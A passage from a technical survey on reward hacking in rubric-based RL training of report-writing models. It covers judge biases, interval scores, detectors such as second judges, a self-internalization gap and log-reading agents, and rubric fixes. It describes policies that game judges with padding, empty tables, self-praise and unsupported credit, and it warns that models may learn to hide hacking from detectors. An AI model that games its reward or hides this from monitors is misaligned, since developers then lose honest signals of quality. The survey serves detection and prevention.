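This is the best evidence that presentation itself can change a verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its verdict on 22.1% of the formatting pairs but only 1.7% of the pairs with added detail. Some switches could be random, since judges don't always give the same answer twice, but the low rate for added detail makes randomness unlikely to explain most of the switches for formatting.

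The low figures for numerical detail seem to contradict the idea that judges defer to numbers. Length may explain the discrepancy, since a judge can think through one suspicious number in a short answer, but a research report may contain hundreds, with sources the judge can't see. Smaller judge models seem more susceptible even on short answers. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases automatically, found that Qwen3-8B favors answers that look more precise even when the precision is wrong. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human judges and language models.

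Evidence from academic writing is weaker because it is correlational. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared ChatGPT's quality scores for 99,277 journal articles, based on titles and abstracts, with indicators of human judgment. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, sentence length correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores (0.31) than with human scores (0.15). The human scores in that sample were Thelwall's own estimates, and the study didn't look at tables or numerical detail.

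None of these studies tests whether adding an empty table to a research report changes its rubric score. The closest experiment is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where naming an item without analysis raised the score of medical answers.

### When a range says too little

A quantified range should show how uncertain a number is, but the criterion "gives a range" doesn't require that. A forecast that data centres will use between 10 and 10,000 TWh in 2030 meets the criterion, although the range is too wide to plan around. A forecast of 800 to 1,100 TWh also meets it, even if the model picked both numbers because they sounded reasonable.

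Readers need a range as narrow as the evidence allows, with some indication of how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. If the experts disagree widely, the range should be wide, because a narrow one would mislead.

Statisticians measure this with the *interval score*, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972. The forecaster gives a lower end $L$ and an upper end $U$ and states how likely the outcome $y$ is to fall between them. If that probability is $1-\alpha$, the score is

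$$S = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-U,\,0)$$

The first term is the width of the range. The other two are zero if the outcome falls inside the range, and otherwise add $2/\alpha$ for each unit by which it falls outside. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each TWh outside the range adds 10 points to the score.

| Actual use in 2030 | Score for 500 to 2,000 TWh | Score for 800 to 1,100 TWh |
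|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TWh | 1,500 | 300 |
| 1,200 TWh | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| 1,500 TWh | 1,500 | 4,300 |

The wide range contains all three outcomes and scores 1,500 every time. The narrow range scores 300 when it contains the actual figure. If actual use is 1,200 TWh, the narrow range misses by 100 and scores 300 + 10 × 100 = 1,300, which is slightly better than the wide range. The narrow range does worse than the wide one if use is above 1,220 TWh or below 680. *FinBench* (2026), which applies the score to financial forecasts, calls the two faults the score penalizes "cowardice" and "recklessness".

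The penalty of $2/\alpha$ makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 15% chance that use will exceed 1,100 TWh. Raising the upper end by 1 TWh adds 1 point of width but reduces the expected penalty by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points, so it improves the expected score. The gain disappears when the chance of exceeding the upper end falls to 10%. The same holds at the lower end, which leaves an 80% chance of the outcome falling between them.

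The score is in the units of the forecast, so it can't be averaged sensibly over questions about terawatt-hours and questions about deaths. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) handles this by comparing forecasters only on the same question. It also combines the scores for 50%, 80% and 90% ranges with the error of the central estimate, so a forecaster has to get more than one range right. GRPO would have little trouble with units because it compares reports on a single question.

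### How good models' ranges are

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 numerical questions whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of that year's silver supply shortfall. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles from before September, and had to give ranges that would contain the right answer 90% of the time. None of them achieved this. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports the same overconfidence on a different set of estimates.

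Models' usual fault is giving ranges that are too narrow, and they do worse when the prompt doesn't specify a probability. Without one, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the answer fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and its average interval score, calculated on a logarithmic scale, worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. A rubric that only requires "a range" also doesn't specify a probability.

Training on a criterion that rewards quantified ranges might produce falsely precise ranges more readily than absurdly wide ones, because the judge doesn't know the outcome, so it can't penalize a miss, and a precise-looking range may impress it more. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training a report-writing agent on such a criterion and checking how its ranges changed.

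Three studies of other tasks show how much the details of a reward can matter. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes training a model to produce statistical intervals. Its reward accounts for width because rewarding coverage alone could encourage excessively wide intervals. That concern was a reason for the design rather than an experimental result.

In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), researchers trained models to predict numbers with known answers and built 90% intervals from the spread of each model's repeated predictions. The share of answers inside the intervals differed from 90% by an average of 15 percentage points after fine-tuning alone, 42 points with a reward based on squared error, and 3 points with a reward for the whole distribution of predictions. Rewarding accurate single predictions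 can evidently make a model's uncertainty much less informative.

In the third study, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence. One reward penalized the squared gap between confidence and correctness (the Brier score). Accuracy fell from 11.4% to 0.1%, because a model can get a nearly perfect score by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence. When the reward also included a point for being correct, accuracy rose to 18.9%.

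A policy might game the interval score in a similar way if it can choose which quantity to forecast. A range for data centres' electricity use next month would be narrow and likely to be right, but of little help to someone planning for 2030. To prevent this, the rubric would have to fix the quantity, the year and the probability in advance.

### Checking a range before the outcome is known

The larger obstacle is that the interval score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so a forecast for 2030 can't be scored until that year's figures exist. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using their version of the score as a training reward, which would work for questions that have already resolved. An agent with live search could look up those answers, so training would need a collection of sources that all predate the outcome, like theirs. Many ranges in reports also concern things nobody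 will ever measure exactly, such as how much electricity AI would have used without a particular policy.

A judge with access to the sources can still check how the report arrived at its range.

| What to check | For a range of 800 to 1,100 TWh in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Source | Do the cited forecasts contain these figures? |
| Method | If the report calculated the range, does repeating the calculation give the same result? |
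| Assumptions | What would have to happen for use to be 800 rather than 1,100? |
| Consistency | Do the sources cover the same region, year and kind of use, and does the range match the report's own table? |

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, its answer included an unrequested "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. The lower end assumed a projected decline and the upper end assumed that the recent trend would continue, so a reader can check the assumptions. But the answer gave no probability that the range would contain the true figure, so nobody can calculate an interval score, even after 2027.

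More consistency checks are possible if a report contains several forecasts. A 50% range should fit inside the 90% range for the same quantity, and regional forecasts should be compatible with the worldwide total. A program can check much of this without waiting for the outcome or relying on a judge's impression.

These checks would catch an invented range more reliably than a badly calibrated one. A report could take its range from two real forecasts that share a mistaken assumption about chip efficiency, describe them accurately and pass every check. A very wide range could also pass if the report found an extreme forecast for each end. To catch that, the judge would have to assess whether the sources are reliable enough to set the limits.

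## Finding out during training that a rubric is being gamed

You can't tell from the training reward that a policy is gaming it, because gaming raises the reward too. Yang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, the policy earned about 95% of the available reward. Every 20 steps, they also tested it on ResearchQA questions it had not trained on, using a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its score on those questions peaked near step 200, then fell about 22 points by step 600.

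A developer needs a second signal, besides the rubric score, to notice such a decline. Possible signals differ in which of the three sources of gaming they can reveal: the judge's mistakes, the rubric's omissions, or the adding up of points, which lets points earned on some items make up for points lost on others.

| Signal | What it needs | Cost | What it can reveal | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
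| A stronger judge with a rubric | A better model than the training judge | About 20 times the training judge's price | Mainly the judge's mistakes | Medical and scientific answers |
| Criteria kept out of training | Experts to write them | One more round of judging per check | Omissions and compensation, where the new criteria cover them | Medical answers |
| A comparison without the rubric | A strong judge and answers from before training | One more round of judging per check | All three, subject to the judge's own preferences | Medical, scientific, writing and dialogue answers |
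| The policy's own probabilities | Access to the policy | About 3,000 sampled answers per check, but no judge | Mainly the judge's mistakes | Medical and scientific answers |
| An agent that reads the training log | Saved answers and scores | About $0.05 per run | Habits visible in the text | Instruction following and medical answers |
| Expert readers | People who know the subject | About $2 per reading, without fact-checking | All three | Web-research reports, after training |

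Scoring edited answers before training, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, can expose a bad incentive, but it can't show whether a policy has exploited it.

### Checking with a second judge

Measuring the exploitation rate takes three frontier models at every checkpoint. Yang and colleagues used one as a stronger judge, which still cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Their warning sign was the stronger judge's score falling while the training judge's score kept rising. They ignored the size of the gap between the two scores, because a judge that is merely stricter would give lower scores throughout. A fixed bias in either judge can't make the scores move in opposite directions, but the stronger judge's mistakes could if they change as the policy changes.

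On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell slightly, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In nearly all the disagreements, the training judge passed a criterion that the stronger judge failed. At the end of training, the training judge had wrongly failed at most 3.1% of the criteria.

A second judge with a checklist may detect other kinds of gaming too late. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, more than 60% of the fall in appropriateness, measured on the physicians' separate criteria, came in the first 50 steps. The two studies used different judges and test questions, so their step counts aren't directly comparable. Even so, a stronger judge's rubric score could plausibly keep rising long after the advice starts to get worse, so separate criteria need to be in use from the first few dozen steps.

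Some warning signs of gaming take almost no work to detect. Late in Yang and colleagues' standard science run, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 in the second half of that run, compared with 0.347 in a run that showed less gaming. Low entropy alone is weak evidence of gaming, since a policy's output could also become less varied by converging on a good way to write.

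### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues devised a signal that needs no second judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary writing resembles what it writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write 10 answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each token of those answers with the rubric in view, and average the logarithms of the probabilities.
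3. Remove the rubric and repeat the calculation on the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

The self-internalization gap is the mean difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(\ell_{ij}^{\text{without}} - \ell_{ij}^{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers to each, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $j$ to question $i$. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its context. Suppose the averages for a report on data centres are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, the drop is only about 10%, and the policy has come closer to writing such reports without the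 rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it never signaled that training should stop early.

The high correlations are weaker evidence in the two runs with the strong training judge, because everything rose until near the end. The two runs with GPT-4o-mini are better evidence, because the gap stopped closing around the time the reference score stopped improving. The pattern also held for larger policies. With 14 billion parameters, the gap and the reference score both peaked at step 200. With 32 billion, the gap peaked at step 325 and the reference score at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% at the training judge's peak.

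Two checks support this reading of the gap. Answers grew most in the runs where the gap stalled, so longer answers alone don't close it. Answers written with the rubric in view also kept their quality during training, with the reference judges scoring them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout in medicine. The untrained model already scored 0.75 with the rubric in view, probably because much of the content was already in the rubric.

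The gap can fail to reveal gaming that the rubric rewards. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. This can happen because the calculation uses an answer written to satisfy the rubric as the ideal. If the rubric rewards tables and has no criterion against padding, a policy that adds pointless tables unprompted may close the gap.

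None of these policies could search. A research-writing agent that sees the rubric might also search for different things, so a developer would have to decide whether to compare whole attempts or only reports written from the same pages.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also compares answers written with and without access to the rubric, but has a judge score them on each criterion. The per-criterion scores show which criteria a policy can meet only when it sees them, though they reintroduce the judge's mistakes.

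### Planting a bias to date the onset

It is hard to test a detector on an ordinary training run, because nobody knows when the gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues made the starting point measurable with CHERRL (June 2026), a training environment with a known bias in the reward. One judge scores the answer normally. A second judge looks for a particular habit, and the policy gets a bonus if the habit is present:

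$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the habit and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical conversations. On each dataset, they planted four biases in separate runs, which rewarded particular words or phrases, warm closing remarks, self-praise, and a three-part format.

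They dated the onset to when the biased reward exceeded the clean one by a set amount and the habit appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common date. This date marks when the habit took hold, which may come before the answers get worse.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were warm closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced them in those settings.

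| Dataset | Habit rewarded | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

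The gaming made the model worse in some runs. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained with the clean reward scored 47.4, and the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1.

An odds ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in good answers than in the rest during the first 60 steps. Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers also reinforces whatever habits come with them. If that is right, research-writing agents may quickly learn to overuse tables and long source lists, since good reports often contain them.

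The evidence for this explanation is thin because each dataset has only three biases. Comparing the datasets weakens it further. In runs with a bonus of 1 instead of 0.5, the three-part format had a higher ratio than the HealthBench phrases (0.95 against 0.87), but its onset came almost 200 steps later.

The results here and in the work of Mahmoud and colleagues also come from single runs, so hacking may start at a different time in another run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that hacking in coding tasks began at substantially different times in repeated runs. They therefore use a few smaller runs to predict a range of likely onsets before training starts.

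### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used the six hacked runs to test a detection agent. The agent receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores from each training step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what habit the model has developed, writes programs to count how often the habit appears, and narrows down when it began.

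The best version found hacking in all six runs. Its estimated onsets were off by 20 steps on average. Four were late (by 4, 7, 16 and 82 steps) and two were early (by 5 and 6). The largest error was for the three-part format, which developed gradually, but even that estimate fell within the range across thresholds. Each run cost about $0.05. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in all six runs but dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps, missed it in three runs, and showing the monitor the scores didn't help.

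The paper gives no false-alarm rate. The test left out the two settings where hacking never appeared, and an agent that always raised an alarm would also have found all six cases. The agent read the complete log after training had finished, so its 20-step error doesn't measure how late an alarm would come in live use. A live monitor at step 132 couldn't use later steps to check whether a suspicious habit would take over.

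The agent also didn't always identify the problem correctly. In the HealthBench run that rewarded phrases such as "feel free", it detected the phrase but labelled the problem as growing length. A developer who trusted that label might have penalized long answers without removing the phrases. With research reports, an agent like this could probably detect that tables had become more common, but judging whether they helped the reader would be much harder.

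Two other methods examine the model's internals instead of its answers. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses the gradients that an answer produces, and tests this on mathematics, code and logic. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses the model's internal activity as it writes. The models in that paper had learned to hack from worked examples, so the results may not carry over to hacking that develops through rubric training.

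Deng and colleagues warn that intervening during training can encourage a model to hide its hacking, whichever detector is used. It therefore seems safer to use a detector to decide when to stop training than to add its output to the reward.

### Can judges of long reports serve as detectors?

A judge that compares checkpoints without the rubric could reveal all three sources of gaming, but only if it can tell good reports from bad ones. Chen and colleagues tested this ability with LongJudgeBench, whose 1,944 items include the two collections of research reports described earlier, as well as scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The items average about 9,250 tokens, and people provided the reference judgments.

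Across 32 combinations of judge and instructions, average accuracy was 56.4%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference answer, reached 67.4%, but most research questions have no reference answer. GPT-5.2 did worse on average than several open models, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it judges.

A judge with low accuracy on single items can still help detect gaming, because the developer only needs to know which checkpoint is better overall. Suppose one checkpoint wrote the better report on all 300 test questions, and a judge picked the better report 60% of the time. The judge would favor that checkpoint about 180 times, well above the 150 expected by chance. Showing the judge both reports together also avoids many of the ties and reversals that Liu and colleagues found when judges scored reports separately. The developer should repeat each comparison with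 the reports in the opposite order, because order can affect a judge's choice. On LongJudgeBench's creative-writing pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times in 78.7% of cases, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6.

Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, though. In one case, a user asked about Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data over the web, and received a report of about 14,000 tokens that mostly described a different technology. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37. Rubric training can produce long, well-organized reports that miss the point in this way, so the judge may be least reliable on the reports that a developer most needs to detect.

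The results in *DRBench Pro* (2026) are more encouraging. Rubric-based scores for 72 research reports had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with experts' assessments. But those reports came from six different agents, which may be easier to tell apart than two checkpoints of one agent.

In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), people who were shown a judge's scores and explanations accepted 97.5% of its scores on individual criteria as reasonable. Accepting a plausible explanation is easier than reaching the same score independently, so LongJudgeBench, whose annotators scored the reports themselves, is the better test.

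### What expert readers add

Expert readers can notice faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric, and they don't share a language model's biases about writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI. An AI judge reversed that order, rating human drafts 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. The judge agreed moderately with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but agreed less on whether its claims had support.

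Experts also disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five readers compared each of 10 pairs of AI-written research reports without knowing which method had produced them. Two readers agreed only 58% of the time, while an AI judge agreed with an individual reader 68% of the time. If each pair has a right answer and readers make mistakes independently, 58% agreement implies each reader is right about 70% of the time. A majority of five would then be right about 84% of the time, so a useful check needs several readers per pair.

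Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 to have at least two people score each of 640 reports, or roughly $1.80 per reading. At that rate, having three people compare 100 pairs of reports from two checkpoints would cost a little over $1,000, and repeating this every 20 steps of a 600-step run would cost about $32,000. Detecting gaming would probably cost more, because Chen's readers assessed structure, presentation and bias without checking all the facts. Annotating the medical reviews cost 58,000 yuan (about $8,000) at roughly 100 yuan an hour, which implies about 580 hours of work.

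Researchers have used blind reading on web-research reports, but mainly to compare finished systems. For *QUEST* (2026), four people ranked reports from four agents on 100 tasks, considering readability, insight, completeness and how well the reports followed instructions. QUEST's average rank was 2.29, close to Google's agent (2.09) and well ahead of Tongyi DeepResearch (3.79). Those rankings could fail to reflect unsupported citations, and they can't show whether an earlier checkpoint of QUEST wrote better reports.

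The closest thing to a check for gaming during a web-research agent's training is DR Tulu's series of benchmark scores, which mostly depend on rubrics and model judges. But its main run lasted 70 days, so people could have read reports from successive checkpoints. At Chen and colleagues' rate, having three readers compare 100 pairs of reports each week would have cost about $11,000 in total.

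## Changing the rubric or the training to prevent gaming

A developer can try to prevent gaming by repairing the rubric before training or by changing how the rubric produces a reward during training. After a detector has flagged a hack, the developer can also limit the hack's effect on the model. Researchers have tried the methods below on chat, medical and scientific questions, or on code. None of these experiments involved training an agent to search and write reports, which DR Tulu's developers did with evolving rubrics.

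### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find and fix flaws in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. Its system, RubricArmor, works in rounds. An attacker model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion but fail the task in some serious way. If the judge gives the answer full marks, another model, which isn't given the rubric, checks whether the fault is real and serious. If so, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch it. The system keeps the change only if the judge now fails the answer on at least one criterion and a reviewer model confirms that the other valid requirements are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

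In one example, the rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the fix is to add a check on the location.

The team measured a rubric's quality by using it to choose between two answers when the better one was known. RubricArmor's rubrics were right 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a complete bad answer.

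The team then trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 chat queries. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter model won 39.6% of its comparisons with a reference model, slightly less than the 40.0% with the best rival's rubrics. After a statistical correction for length, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9%, so its model depended less on long answers. These results are only indirect evidence that RubricArmor prevents gaming.

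RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls per question, but the developer runs them only once. The same model plays every role except the judge's, so if the attacker can't find a fault, the repair model will probably leave it unfixed. The search also counts only answers with full marks as successful attacks. Report A in the data-centre example outscores Report B but fails the explanation criterion, so it wouldn't count. RubricArmor therefore doesn't address compensation between criteria, which ProRubric's grouping targets.

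### Separating excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward's mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. Suppose we rank a model's possible answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the proxy reward puts them in a different order. If training also penalizes drifting from the original model, the expected true quality afterwards is

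$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answer at position $u$ in the proxy's order, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top tenth of the proxy's order carries about 63% of the weight, and the bottom half carries less than 1%. Confusing a bad answer with a terrible one therefore costs very little, but putting padded answers at the top costs a lot.

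To distinguish more accurately among the best answers, the method collects answers from strong models, scores them with the current rubric and takes the top two. A language model then turns the difference between them into a new or revised criterion. In one medical example, two answers tied until the rubric also required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics as rewards and compared it with Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. On health questions, the model trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of strong, varied answers raised the win rate to 34.4%, while refining them on one pair from a weaker model raised it only to 22.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, a deliberate choice that removes differences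 in taste but may make the gains look more general than they are. The score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

The refined rubrics picked the better of two strong answers only 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong. In extended runs, the model's quality held up for longer but still declined.

The method needs answers from strong models for every question. Those models haven't trained against the rubric, so their answers are unlikely to show the patterns that a policy develops in that training. The refinements can also add new things for an answer to include. The most common type, 16.7% of refinements, required an explicit statement, justification or declaration, while 11.7% shifted a criterion from superficial to substantive qualities.

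### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Rubric Dropout leaves the criteria as they are but removes a random share of them from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to a question are scored on the same shortened rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

In the data-centre example, Report A beats Report B by 1 point under the full rubric. Dropping two of the five criteria leaves ten possible rubrics, and Report A wins under five of them and loses under the other five. Its average lead falls to 0.6 points. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a table and a long source list less reliable, but doesn't remove it.

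Yang and colleagues suggest that this discourages catering to the judge because a template that satisfies "well-organized" pays only when that criterion is in use. An answer that is better in many ways should score well whichever criteria remain. Before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, dropout changes an answer's average advantage only by a constant factor, so any benefit must come from the noise it adds. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the variance of that noise is

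$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average. The noise is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one heavy criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. It also has an awkward implication for the data-centre rubric, where the heaviest criterion is the explanation, so the noise could slow down learning to explain as well.

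They track gaming with two measures. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score minus the score from a stronger "gold" judge. The *overclaim fraction* is the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the gold judge rejects. If only the training judge accepts "Forecasts differ widely" as Report A's explanation, the gap is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the overclaim fraction is one in five.

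This table compares Qwen3-8B trained with the full rubric to Qwen3-8B trained with about half of the criteria dropped. All figures except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Domain | Reward | Gold score at its peak | Gold score | Proxy–gold gap | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| | Half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
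| Science | Full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| | Half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the medical run without dropout at its peak would give a better model than the dropout run gave on average late in training.

The medical gain could also be chance. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the first run that dropped half the criteria averaged 26.2, against 23.2 for the full rubric, but a repeat averaged only 23.1. The gain in science is more convincing because it appears at all three model sizes. The science gain was also largest on the kinds of criteria that matter most in a research report. At step 600, the 8-billion-parameter model met 55.9% of the criteria asking for comparisons, up from 41.9%, while the share it met of those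 asking for examples rose only from 59.5% to 63.4%.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, and if dropout removes one, the other keeps rewarding the same habit. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping groups of similarly worded criteria together. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The largest gain was in the unstable medical setting with the 4-billion-parameter model, where ordinary dropout had done better in an earlier pair of runs.

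Dropout can't supply a missing criterion. If the full rubric has no item against padding, neither does any part of it.

### Giving credit only for what is there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on credit for content that is entirely absent, which it calls *Vacuous Credit*. In one case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the requirement as met.

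To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet it. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini passed 93.1% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 95.0%. The first two figures depend on GPT-5.5's deletions being complete, but they suggest that a judge's verdict often has little to do with the content the criterion requires.

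In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit for the criterion is the lowest of the three scores.

If a judge gave the sentence "Forecasts differ widely" 0.9 for satisfying the explanation criterion but 0 for containing an explanation, the sentence would earn nothing. A further factor cuts the reward by up to half for irrelevant, incoherent or wordy answers.

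On the open-ended tasks, the reward also includes a reading test. A small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the test excludes questions that the small model can get right without it. For the data-centre report, one question might be "Which forecast assumes the fastest growth in AI?" A pointless table wouldn't help the small model answer that. But someone has to write the questions from known facts, which is difficult when the research question is open.

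After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites ambiguous wording, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It keeps a rewrite only if the new wording makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed.

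On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 78.4%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GRPO. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 76.6% without adapting the rubric. It also did slightly better than MetaRubric on HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria (13.3 against 13.0). Every result comes from a single run, so it's hard to say how much of the gain is due to the new way of giving credit. Removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2.

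A developer can't simply reuse the finished rubric, because training a new model with it from the start gave a HealthBench-Hard score of 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The revisions seem to help mainly by responding to the policy's current mistakes. Each new model therefore needs its own revisions as well as the extra scores, which is a lot of work. The procedure also still adds up the points, so easy criteria can make up for a missing explanation.

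### Writing criteria by comparing new answers with old ones

DR Tulu's evolving rubrics come from comparing a policy's current reports with each other, so they can miss a habit that every report shares. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares each new answer with one from an earlier version of the policy. A language model, instructed to distinguish helpful answers from those gaming the system, lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria. Eight comparisons per question produce about eight new criteria. One new criterion required an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

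Comparing current reports with an older one that has no pointless tables would show the new habit of adding them. But a criterion against pointless tables still has no effect while every current report contains one.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval. The last column corrects for the advantage that judges give to longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
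|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With fixed general criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points, but correcting for length removed the entire gain. The new criteria did improve the results, but by much less than the ordinary win rates suggest, and fixed general criteria achieved most of that improvement at far lower cost. On GPQA-Diamond, a science exam with known answers, accuracy was 38.1% with comparisons to the previous step and 36.2% with human-written rubrics alone.

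The method requires extra computation to generate the older answers and call another model throughout training. It improves the criteria but not the judge, which can still pass an answer merely for including a promise not to list too many items.

### Containing what a model learns from a hack

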